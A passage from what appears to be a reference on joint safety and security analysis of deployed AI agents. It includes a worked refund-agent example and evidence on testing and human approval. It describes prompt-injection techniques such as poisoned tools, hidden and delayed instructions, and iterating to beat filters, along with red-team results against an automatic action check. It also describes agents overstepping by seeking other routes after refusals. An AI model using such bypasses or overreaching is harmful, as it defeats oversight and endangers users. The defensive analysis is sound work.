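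Those models are now long out of date. Raeisdanaei and colleagues, who work with a solar-car racing team at the University of Toronto, gave the newer GPT-4o a picture of the whole control structure along with the losses and hazards. People still drew the diagram and reviewed every suggestion. The researchers report high accuracy on an example from the STPA handbook, but they measured how many of the model's suggestions an engineer accepted, not how many hazards it missed. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training.

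*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) deals with omissions more directly. Its tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The blank entries prevent a tired or careless analyst from skipping a type, but they can't help with a controller missing from the diagram, such as the shop's forgotten invoicing program.

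The tools add hazards of their own. Tetteh and colleagues warn that a language model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". They applied STPA to their own tool and derived rules against such errors. The rules raised the average safety score by 79% on 20 test prompts written to provoke unsafe behaviour. Stronger models did better at finding the tool's own hazards. A pair of Claude models recovered all eight principles that the researchers considered necessary for governing the tool, and a weaker pair recovered three. They counted a principle as recovered when certain words appeared in the analysis, so these counts are only a rough guide to the quality of the analysis.

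Language models are less suitable for scoring failures in FMEA. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of this work, finds that language models can suggest failures and speed up the writing, but that their estimates of severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent. This is unsurprising, since a model has no better data than the shop does on how often the shop's agent will choose the wrong volume.

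A small company can probably use these tools best by having a language model propose unsafe commands and scenarios, and having people who know the systems check the diagram and the results. An employee who remembers the invoicing program is more useful for this than more generated scenarios.

### What hazard analysis doesn't tell a team about attackers

A team may learn from a hazard analysis that the agent could receive a false list of volumes, but not how an attacker would falsify it. The analyst might think of a delay or a software bug and propose refreshing the list more often. That wouldn't stop a thief who has published a poisoned tool that alters the list each time the agent reads it. ATLAS describes that technique and records cases of its use. None of the four methods includes a similar catalogue, so a team without security experience could find the right hazard and still choose a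 remedy that an attacker can easily bypass.

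## Can security and safety analysis be joined, and should they be?

A team could try to get the strengths of both hazard analysis and an attack matrix by running one combined analysis. Engineers have published methods for this since the 2000s. These methods work well for listing losses and describing the system, but less well for estimating likelihoods, because accidents happen by chance while attackers choose when and how to strike.

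### Why neither can absorb the other

Suppose two filters check every document an agent reads for text that could make the agent delete something, and each filter misses one dangerous document in 100. If the misses are independent, one dangerous document in 10,000 gets past both (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). This may be a fair estimate for accidents, such as a software manual with unlucky wording.

An attacker can keep trying until a document gets past both filters. If each attempt is a new, random rewording, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. That is about 63% after 10,000 attempts, which a program could make in a day. An attacker who can test the filters one at a time needs only 200 attempts on average, 100 to find a trick that beats the first filter and 100 to find one that beats the second, if both tricks work in the same document. The attacker can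 then reuse that document, and both filters will miss it every time. The 1% miss rate still holds for ordinary documents, but not for documents an attacker has designed to get past the filters.

Estimates based on motive, such as NIST's ratings for attacks, don't measure how often accidents will happen. If nobody has a reason to attack a charity that delivers meals, the rating should be very low, but the charity's own agent could still delete a table with a misleading name.

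Blokland and Reniers, in a chapter of *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), explain why the two fields estimate risk differently. The same accidents recur in different places, so safety researchers can collect statistics about them. Adversaries keep inventing new tactics, so past figures are a poor guide and security researchers need other tools, such as game theory. Anyone joining the two analyses therefore has to keep separate likelihoods for accidents and attacks, or justify combining them into a single figure.

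### STPA-Sec: one diagram, two kinds of cause

STPA is fairly easy to extend to attacks because its first three steps don't depend on why a command is unsafe. The extension, STPA-Sec, keeps those steps unchanged, and in the last step analysts look for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. In another chapter of the same book, Leveson, who created STPA, gives the example of an operator who fails to close a valve because he thinks it is already closed. A broken sensor may have misled him, or an attacker may have falsified the reading.

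Leveson argues that the best safeguards against accidents and attacks are often the same, citing Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The unsafe command was to speed up centrifuges that were already at their maximum speed. A controller might give that command through an innocent error or because somebody had deceived it, and a mechanical speed limiter would prevent the damage in both cases.

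The example is convincing, but it depends on the choice of safeguard. A second digital speed sensor would also protect against a broken sensor, but a worm that can falsify one reading may be able to falsify two. The limiter is better because software can't change it. To see this, an analyst has to know what an attacker could reach, and STPA-Sec doesn't supply that knowledge.

Evidence on how well STPA-Sec performs is limited. STPA did best in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's student experiment, but the experiment did not test the security extension. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis of In-vehicle Diagnostic and Software* (2020) summarises a comparison by Wei, who applied STPA-Sec and another joint method, CHASSIS, to autonomous vehicles. STPA-Sec was stronger on people and organisations, while CHASSIS follows the flow of information and considers what attackers and other misusers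 might do. The summary gives no numbers, but it suggests each method would miss some of what the other finds.

*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes STPA-SafeSec, one attempt by other researchers to fill the gaps. STPA-SafeSec adds security requirements, links the abstract diagram to real components, and covers security problems that don't affect safety.

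### SAHARA and FMVEA: adding attackers to a list of failures

Some joint methods start from a system's components instead. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines the hazard analysis that car makers use with STRIDE, a security checklist covering six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

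In SAHARA, analysts go through the components with the checklist and grade each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker would need and by how serious the result would be. The grade helps determine how many countermeasures the threat needs. If a threat could endanger people, the safety analysts add it to their own work as another possible cause of a hazard. The two analyses are otherwise separate, and information passes mostly from security to safety, so SAHARA is less likely to reveal a safety measure that makes an attack easier.

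FMVEA (failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) is closer to a merger. It extends FMEA so that one table contains both failures and attacks. Two entries for the online shop with the coding agent might look like this:

| Column | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The agent's storage token | The agent's storage token |
| What goes wrong | The agent deletes the live volume | A thief deletes the live volume |
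| Cause | Two volumes have similar names | The token is in a file that a malicious tool can read |
| Effect | The shop loses a day's orders | The same, unless the thief deletes the backups too |
| What determines the likelihood | How many deletions the agent makes, and how often it picks the wrong volume | Who would want to harm the shop, how skilled they are, and how easily they could get the token |

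The two entries involve the same component and their effects mostly overlap, so the shop can see that one change, a token that can't delete live volumes, would deal with both. Their causes and likelihoods stay separate. FMVEA doesn't replace a detailed study of attacks. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) describes a railway project in which analysts used attack trees to work out how an attack would proceed and FMVEA only to assess the effects and the risk.

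### Attack-fault trees

An attack tree is a fault tree for attacks, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that could achieve it below. An attack-fault tree puts attackers' steps and accidental failures in one diagram that leads to a single loss. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares 14 formal models for joint analysis, half of which combine the two kinds of tree.

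The diagrams look alike, but their probabilities are calculated differently. Suppose a thief could get the shop's token through a poisoned tool, with a 30% chance of success, or through a fake email to the owner, with a 20% chance. If these were two independent accidents, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Attack trees normally use 30%, the higher of the two individual chances, because they assume that the attacker picks the best route. If the thief tried both, the chance would again be 44%.

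Kolb and colleagues also note that tree models assume the events at the bottom of the tree are independent, which can cause a much larger error. The shop's original fault tree, which gave the backup a 5% chance of failing, put a permanent loss of orders at about once in 670 years. Now suppose a thief has a 1% chance of wiping the live volume each year.

- If the backup is as likely to survive the thief as it is to survive an accident, a permanent loss happens about once in 500 years.
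- If the thief wants to ruin the shop and deletes the backups first, a permanent loss happens about once in 87 years.

An analyst can draw the second case correctly by adding the deletion of the backups as a step in the attack, but only if they think of that step first. The thief's 0.01 is also a guess. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) quotes Brooke and Paige, who adapted fault trees for security and found it "difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events".

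*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) argues that merging everything into a single score hides the differences between safety and security. It instead calculates trade-offs, producing a set of options in which none is better than another on every measure. For example, the set might include a cheap attack that works only if a part has already failed and an expensive one that always works. A defender can then consider both, although someone still has to supply the figures for the calculation.

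Joint models are also weak at representing how safety and security affect each other. Kolb and colleagues distinguish four relationships: one requirement may depend on another, reinforce it, conflict with it or not affect it. Only five of the 14 models could express all four, and none had introduced a new construct for the purpose. The researchers also found no large case studies, and the more realistic examples, such as an oil pipeline, were medium-sized. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a later survey with the same conclusion, so the problem evidently persisted.

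### Safety cases and the two car standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree of claims. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) compares these diagrams with attack trees, which instead break down how an attack could succeed. In a security-informed safety case, the claims must also hold when someone is trying to make them false.

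For example, the shop might claim that its agent can't delete live orders because the hosting company blocks the deletion of any volume without the label "temporary". A security reviewer would ask who can change the labels. If the agent's token allows this, a thief who stole the token could relabel the live volume and then delete it. The agent could do the same if it were determined to finish a clean-up, so the reviewer's question about attackers also reveals how an accident could happen. The safety case makes the weak assumption about labels easier to see, but the shop still needs a reviewer who knows how attackers work.

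Car makers keep the two analyses further apart, using ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, for cybersecurity. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by the severity of the injuries, how often a car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could avoid harm. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they rate the damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. Injuries count under both standards, but neither equates the feasibility of an attack with the failure rate of a part.

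Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, describes in a white paper how its software looks for dependencies between the hazards found in a safety analysis and the threats found in a security analysis. Engineers then use these dependencies to design tests. This approach coordinates the two analyses more than it merges them, and many companies do less. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues report in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that industry still has separate standards and processes for safety and security, and that different teams and authorities often handle the two.

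### Do the integrated AI frameworks analyse accidents?

Two recent AI frameworks claim to cover both safety and security. Both define safety broadly enough to include failures with no attacker, but neither does much to analyse those failures separately.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy with two parts. The security part has 19 objectives, defined as "high-level attacker goals", along with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The safety part lists 25 kinds of harmful content, which Chang and colleagues recognise can occur without an attack. A pharmacy assistant that misreads a decimal point and prints the wrong dose would fit under hallucinations and misinformation.

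The safety part covers only content, however, so it has no place for the PocketOS database deletion. The closest entries in the security part are probably unsafe execution and insufficient access controls, and both are listed under attackers' goals. The full list also repeats the 25 kinds of content as subtechniques of one of the 19 attackers' goals. A pharmacy that used the list would therefore record an accidental misreading as something an attacker wanted to achieve.

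The testing advice has the same emphasis. Chang and colleagues suggest checking whether jailbreaks can force a model to produce each kind of harmful content. They also compare their framework with ATLAS, OWASP's lists and others on seven criteria, and rate their own as fully covering all seven. None of the criteria concerns accidents caused by an agent's actions.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, goes further and treats safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial". In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment. It also gives one- or two-line definitions of several kinds of accident, such as choosing the wrong tool, giving a tool a wrong value and stopping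 before the task is finished.

Ranking wrong tools and wrong values as low-impact risks could mislead a company whose agent holds powerful credentials, because the impact depends on what the tool can destroy. At PocketOS, one command with the wrong target was enough to cause serious damage.

The framework uses an attacker agent to discover risks. This agent plants malicious text and other faults while an evaluator agent records what happens. Some of the planted faults, such as malformed commands, could also occur by accident. The evaluator also measures how well the system chooses its tools and flags departures from the intended course of action. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking a person before any critical and irreversible step, whether or not there are signs of an attack. The framework therefore provides some real protection against accidents, but it does not search systematically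 for their causes.

The case study provides little evidence about accidents. Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's research assistant in 22 attack scenarios, with 21 attacks per scenario and five runs of each attack. They measured the effect at three points in each of the 2,310 runs. The assistant follows fixed steps and doesn't choose its own tools, so the tests couldn't show how often an agent would choose the wrong tool. The published dataset is larger, with 10,796 runs, but only 400 of them (just under 4%) are benign.

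The technique could still be useful for studying accidents. Ghosh and colleagues insert malicious text directly between two components, so they don't have to get a poisoned document through the search system. A team could insert a non-malicious error at the same point, such as an out-of-date list of volumes, and see how the agent responds.

### Should one analysis include the other?

Khlaaf would make threat modelling part of a wider safety assessment, arguing that a safety framework "can often subsume" a threat model when the main concern is harm. Leveson goes further and considers intent largely irrelevant to prevention, except that it adds causes to analyse.

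This view has a clear advantage for AI agents, because a company that starts from the loss of its live data will examine every way the data could be deleted, including ways no thief would think of. Leveson also defines a loss broadly enough to include damage to a company's reputation or the failure of its mission, so the analysis can cover harms that injure nobody. But the extra causes need more work than Leveson's phrase "a few extra causal scenarios" suggests. A thief who deletes the backups before the live data invalidates a probability used elsewhere in the analysis, and a worm that falsifies one sensor's readings may make a second sensor useless.

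Lin and colleagues stress the differences between safety and security. They argue that the two need distinct "toolboxes", and that a clear boundary helps funders and regulators match money and rules to the right problem. They also describe how work on one can damage the other. Explaining how a model works helps engineers correct it but may reveal its weaknesses to attackers, and training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. These are good reasons to keep the methods separate, and equally good reasons for the people who use them to talk to each other. Lin and colleagues also recommend considering safety and security together throughout a system's life.

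The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Khlaaf and Leveson are mostly concerned with where an analysis should begin and what it should include, while Lin and colleagues are mostly concerned with which defences to choose. A company could accept both positions by starting from one list of losses and using different methods to look for accidental and deliberate causes.

There are also practical reasons to keep safety and security teams separate. Menon and Vidalis point out that the two face different legal tests. Safety engineers have to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, whereas operators of essential services have to take security measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves more to the organisation's appetite for risk. Safety law emphasises preventing accidents, which people usually notice at once, while security law puts more weight on detection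 because a breach can continue unnoticed for a long time.

The teams also handle information differently. *Safe and Secure?*, an article by the consultancy Risktec, contrasts the need-to-know habits of security staff with the open communication that safety depends on. A full account of how an agent could wipe the shop's orders would help every employee who works with the agent, but it would help a thief even more. Risktec recommends joint workshops, where the two teams can at least decide together who needs to see which information.

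On present evidence, most companies seem best served by separate security and safety teams that share a list of losses. This avoids having to combine two kinds of likelihood, which the joint methods haven't done convincingly. But the teams can still choose safeguards that work against each other, even if they agree on every loss.

### When safeguards conflict

The standard example is a locked door that must let people out in a fire but keep burglars from getting in. In one model by Kolb and colleagues, the door opens whenever there is a fire and locks whenever there is a burglar. These rules are compatible only if a fire and a burglary never happen together, which the researchers consider unrealistic. A burglar can also trigger both rules at once by setting off the fire alarm to release the lock.

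Working separately, a safety team would probably design a door to unlock when the system fails, and a security team would design it to lock. Many buildings avoid the choice with a bar that opens the door from the inside and leaves it locked from the outside.

Agents can present the same problem. Suppose a hospital's agent reads test results and pages a doctor when a result is dangerous. A separate service checks the agent's permission before each action. If that service breaks down and the agent stops, a patient may wait hours for treatment. If the agent carries on without the check, a thief could disable the service to get at patients' records. The hospital could let the agent page the doctor on duty during a breakdown and block everything else. Somebody has to consider both losses together, and what each safeguard does when it fails, to think of this solution.

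Software can do part of the work of comparing safety and security requirements. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with NIST's guide to risk assessment and checks pairs of these requirements for conflicts. A program might detect that "always page the doctor" conflicts with "never act without a permission check", but people would still have to decide what the agent should do.

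Updates cause a different conflict. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's model releases a new version that resists a prompt injection criminals are already using. The security team wants to install it today, but the safety team wants to repeat its tests first, because its evidence came from the old version. Lin and colleagues warn that a fix can introduce new safety problems or vulnerabilities, so the safety team has good reason to retest.

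If the chance of a successful attack is *a* per day and the tests take *d* days, the risk of waiting is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*d*. With *a* at 0.5% and ten days of tests, this is about 5%. If there is a 2% chance that the new version has a fault that the tests would catch and that would do as much harm as an attack, the hospital should install the update immediately. If the tests take only two days, the risk of waiting falls to about 1%, and the hospital should test first.

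Neither team could make this decision well alone, because one knows more about the attack and the other more about the tests. The figures would also be rough, and the chance of an attack could rise suddenly if somebody published the method. It might be safer to switch off the agent's access to outside documents and its more dangerous tools until the tests are finished. This would cause the hospital some inconvenience for a few days, but the two teams could agree to it without first agreeing on the figures.

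## What would a joint analysis of a deployed AI agent look like?

A team can analyse accidents and attacks together by listing the losses it wants to prevent, finding the agent's commands that could cause them, and looking for both accidental and deliberate causes of each unsafe command. This reference proposes the procedure below, which nobody has tested as a whole. It takes its structure from STPA and its attack methods from ATLAS. In the closest precedent, Doshi and colleagues turned the results of an STPA into enforceable limits for a calendar agent, but they did not use a catalogue of attacks.

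1. State the agent's intended uses and the losses to prevent.
2. Describe who gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. List the ways each important command could be unsafe.
4. Look for causes in ordinary use, outside attackers, malicious users and agent overreach.
5. Write limits that hold whatever the cause, and give each limit an owner.
6. Test with ordinary requests and, separately, with attacks.
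7. After launch, sort incidents by consequence, and repeat the analysis when the system changes.

Suppose a long-distance coach company has an agent that reads customers' email, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. In this invented example, the agent handles 50,000 conversations a month, and about 4,000 of them end in a refund.

### Uses, losses and commands

The company begins with a short version of the operational design domain that Khlaaf recommends. The agent answers customers' questions about their own bookings and refunds fares for coaches that the company cancelled. Injury claims, lost luggage and group bookings go to staff. The managers then agree on three losses:

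- The company pays refunds it doesn't owe.
- A customer's personal data reaches somebody who has no right to it.
- A customer goes without money or information that the company owes them.

Leaked data could do the most harm, because a booking shows where somebody will be and when. That could endanger a person who has left a violent partner. The list also has to include the loss to customers who get no answer, since otherwise an agent that refused every request would count as perfectly safe.

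In the control structure, managers set the refund policy and the agent's permissions, and receive a weekly report. Customers send emails, which may include text that somebody else wrote. The agent looks up bookings in the account database, instructs the payment service to issue refunds, and uses the mail system to send account data. The payment service returns "paid" or "refused", or nothing if the connection drops. The mail system confirms that a message has gone out, but can't confirm who reads it. Two weak points are already clear. The agent doesn't always learn whether a refund went through, and an email address is poor evidence of who is writing.

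The team next applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the two commands that could directly cause the losses. Rismani and colleagues explain that a full description names the controller, the command, the type of error, the circumstances and the hazard that follows. The circumstances matter here because issuing a refund is normally the right thing to do. One full description is "the agent issues a refund again when it doesn't know whether an earlier attempt succeeded, so the company may pay twice". The table uses shorter versions.

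| Type | Issue refund | Send account data |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent doesn't pay a refund that is due | It doesn't send details that a customer needs to travel |
| Given | It pays a refund that isn't due, or pays too much | It sends details to somebody other than the account holder |
| Mistimed | It pays again before it knows the result of an earlier attempt | It sends details to a new address before the customer has confirmed it |
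| Stopped too soon or continued too long | While refunding everyone on a cancelled coach, it misses some passengers or goes on to a coach that ran | It keeps sending trip updates to an address the customer has removed |

### The finished table

The team now looks for causes of each unsafe action. An outside attacker plants something for the agent to read or tampers with its tools, while a malicious user writes to the agent directly. The capitalised names are techniques in the July 2026 version of ATLAS. "None found" means the team thought of no cause, though one may exist.

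| Unsafe action | Ordinary use | Outside attacker | Malicious user | Agent overreach | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due refund withheld | The cancellation isn't in the records yet | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data: fake claims delay real ones | None found | The agent offers vouchers to save the company money | The agent can only pay a claim or pass it to staff | Customer service manager |
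| Refund not due, or too large | The agent reads £8.50 as £850 | LLM Prompt Injection (Indirect): a forwarded email contains hidden instructions | LLM Jailbreak, or a plain lie about a coach that ran | It splits a large refund to avoid needing approval | The payment service refunds only cancelled trips, only to the card that paid, and never more in total than the fare. *This limit works against accidents and attacks* | Payments manager |
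| Refund repeated. *A matrix alone would miss this row* | The payment service pays, but its reply never arrives | None found | A customer sends the same claim in two conversations | After an error, the agent looks for another way to pay | Each ticket has one refund number, and the payment service ignores repeats | Payments manager |
| Group refund incomplete or too wide | The agent loses its place in a long passenger list | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning: somebody adds a coach to the cancelled list | None found | It adds passengers whose coach was only late | Ordinary software pays group refunds from a list that a manager has approved | Operations manager |
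| Needed details withheld | The customer has lost access to an old email account | Chaff data, as above | None found | None found | The agent must pass the case to staff, who phone before departure | Customer service manager |
| Details sent to the wrong person. *A hazard analysis alone would probably miss the outside attack* | Two customers have the same name | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, with Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Impersonation: a former partner poses as the customer | The agent copies in a fellow passenger to help them meet | The mail system sends a booking's details only to the address on that account | Security manager |
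| Details sent to an unconfirmed address | The customer mistypes a new address | Valid Accounts: a thief logs in with a stolen password and changes the address | A relative changes it on a shared computer | The agent treats the request itself as confirmation | A new address works only after the customer confirms it from the old one, or staff check it | Security manager |
| Updates continue too long | The customer asked for them to stop in another conversation | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: a mail tool copies them to a thief | None found | The agent adds a full travel history to be helpful | Fixed templates cover one booking, and updates stop after the trip | Data protection officer |

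A lost reply can cause a repeated refund without any attack, so a team that used only ATLAS would have no reason to think of it. The team doing the joint analysis found it by considering what happens if the agent gives the refund command too early. The payment service can prevent it by treating two requests with the same refund number as one.

A hazard analysis alone would show that account data might reach the wrong person, but the analyst might choose a weak remedy, such as blocking the mail tool during any turn in which the agent reads outside text. MITRE describes how an attacker can bypass this kind of control by telling the agent to wait for a later message or a particular word. The instructions can be inside an image, such as a photo of a ticket, and could take effect when the customer next writes. Limiting which addresses the agent can email would still work, because it doesn't depend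 on when the agent read the instructions.

The refund limit prevents an £850 payment for an £8.50 ticket whether the agent misread the price or obeyed a hidden instruction. It also removes most of an outside thief's profit, because the money can go only to the card used to buy the ticket. But it relies on the list of cancelled coaches, so the agent must not have permission to edit that list.

### Where to put the limits

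The payment service and the mail system should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or misunderstand an instruction in its prompt. MITRE likewise recommends checking inputs and outputs outside the agent. Some limits block an action, while others require one, such as passing a case to staff.

Limits can create new hazards. If the mail system sends details only to the address on the account, customers who have lost access to that address can't get their tickets, so the company needs staff to phone them. Suppose the company also caps refunds at £8,000 a day, twice the normal amount. The cap would limit the losses from an unforeseen fault, but on a snowy day it would also stop payments to hundreds of people with valid claims. An attacker with stolen accounts could also use up the day's allowance. Once the agent reaches the cap, it would be better for it to pass further claims to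 staff than to refuse them.

The agent may also look for a way round a limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews in which software practitioners described agents that stayed within the workspace they were allowed but did more than they were asked. It also notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. If the payment service refuses a second refund, the coach company's agent may try issuing a voucher instead. The company can count vouchers and refunds towards the same total, and pass a conversation to staff after three refusals in a row.

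Each limit needs an owner who can change the system that enforces it. The security manager can't own the refund limit if only the payments manager can change the payment service. Rismani and colleagues consider this kind of traceable responsibility one of the main benefits of STPA.

A thief who controls a customer's mailbox will still receive that customer's bookings, because the mail system can't distinguish the thief from the customer. The company can reduce the harm by leaving home addresses and payment details out of its templates, and it should record the remaining risk as accepted.

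### How much can 3,000 successful tests show?

Before launch, the company runs 3,000 test conversations with the agent and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. The largest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, about 0.1%. If a large number of tests, *n*, produces no failures, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

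| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 a month |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 a month |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 a month |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. A single failure in those tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 79 failures a month. The company might tolerate 50 slow replies, but not 50 bookings sent to strangers. Ruling out even a few such leaks would take tens of thousands of tests, so the company has to rely mainly on enforced limits to prevent the worst losses.

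The bound also requires the tests to resemble real work. The company could choose emails at random from the past year, after removing personal details, so that they include snowy days as well as quiet ones. The test payment service has to drop replies about as often as the real one does, because the repeated refund happens only when a reply is lost. The team should record each unsafe command the agent gives, even if a limit blocks it, so that the results show how often the agent makes mistakes and not just how often they cause harm.

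Adding new emails helps more than repeating the same ones. If the company runs 30 emails 100 times each, it has 3,000 results but may have learned little about other emails. In the worst case, where the agent always gets a given email right or always gets it wrong, the upper bound is nearly 10%.

These bounds don't apply to attackers, because attackers don't choose emails at random. If one in a million possible emails would make the agent leak a booking, a random set of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including one, but an attacker can search for such an email and reuse it.

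The company therefore needs people who know the limits and try to get around them. This adversarial testing produces examples of attacks that work and some idea of how much effort they take. It can also show whether a repair blocks more than the examples that led to it, but it can't produce a failure rate for future attacks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this sort. Auto mode is an automatic check on the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The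 coach company's testers could likewise withhold some of their attacks until after the repairs.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if these count as 720 independent tests, and about 4% if they count as 72. Neither bound applies to a new attacker, because the testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, and someone who tuned them against the current system might do better.

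### Sorting incidents before anyone knows the cause

Suppose the coach company discovers that 40 customers' bookings have gone to the wrong addresses. Staff don't yet know whether a software update mixed up the accounts or somebody attacked the agent. Either way, they should first stop the agent from sending account data, save the logs and warn the customers. A rule that sent accidents to one team and attacks to another could delay all three steps while people argued about the cause.

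The company therefore sorts incidents by their consequences.

| Consequence | First response |
|---|---|
| Money or data is still leaving, or somebody may be in danger | Switch off the command concerned at once, save the logs and contact those affected |
| The harm has stopped but is serious or hard to reverse | Contact those affected and start an investigation the same day |
| The harm is small and reversible | Correct it and review it within a week |
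| A limit blocked the action | Record it as a near miss |

The right response still depends on intent. After an attack, the security manager has to look for stolen passwords and other ways in, while after an accident, correcting the software may be enough. Staff should save the evidence before they repair anything, because a hasty fix may destroy the only sign of an intruder. Ghosh and colleagues warn that without traceable logs, harmful actions are hard to attribute or recover from safely. MITRE recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps and tool use as well as its inputs and outputs.

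Anthropic similarly separated harm from intent when it reviewed coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the severity of harm from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity. The separate grades let Anthropic count serious harm that nobody had clearly requested. Because the review took place after the event, it doesn't show that sorting by consequence works during an emergency.

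Near misses can reveal a missing row before anyone suffers harm. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. If something similar happened at the coach company, the team would add a row about what the agent does when a tool fails, and check the agent's other tools for the same problem.

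There may be too many near misses to read. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. The same rate at the coach company would mean 5,000 conversations a month. The team could count these by row and read only a sample, but it should read every one that fits no row.

The team repeats the affected steps when something changes. If the model changes, it reruns the ordinary and adversarial tests, because the old results came from a different agent. If the agent gets a new tool, the team also identifies the unsafe actions that the tool makes possible. For example, the company might let the agent update customers' email addresses. The mail system would still send details only to the address on the account, but the agent could now change that address first. Changing a permission can likewise undermine a limit that nobody has touched.

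### Can people approve the risky actions?

The evidence suggests that a company would get weak protection if it skipped much of this work and instead asked a person to approve every refund and every message with account data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving" after many requests.

In the largest test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. They rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

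The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their decisions to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few requests might have been more careful, but the study didn't test that.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were working on unfamiliar code that wasn't theirs, so they may have cared less about damage than an owner would. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with other evidence. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed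 actions without review, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do.

The content of an approval request also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send a permitted file to the right auditor, which looks fine on its own, but it has already filled the file with the full invoices.

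| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. The adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Reviewers at the coach company would see far fewer unsafe requests and might well do worse.

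Standing rules can reduce the number of permission requests, but they don't necessarily improve protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, which reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9.

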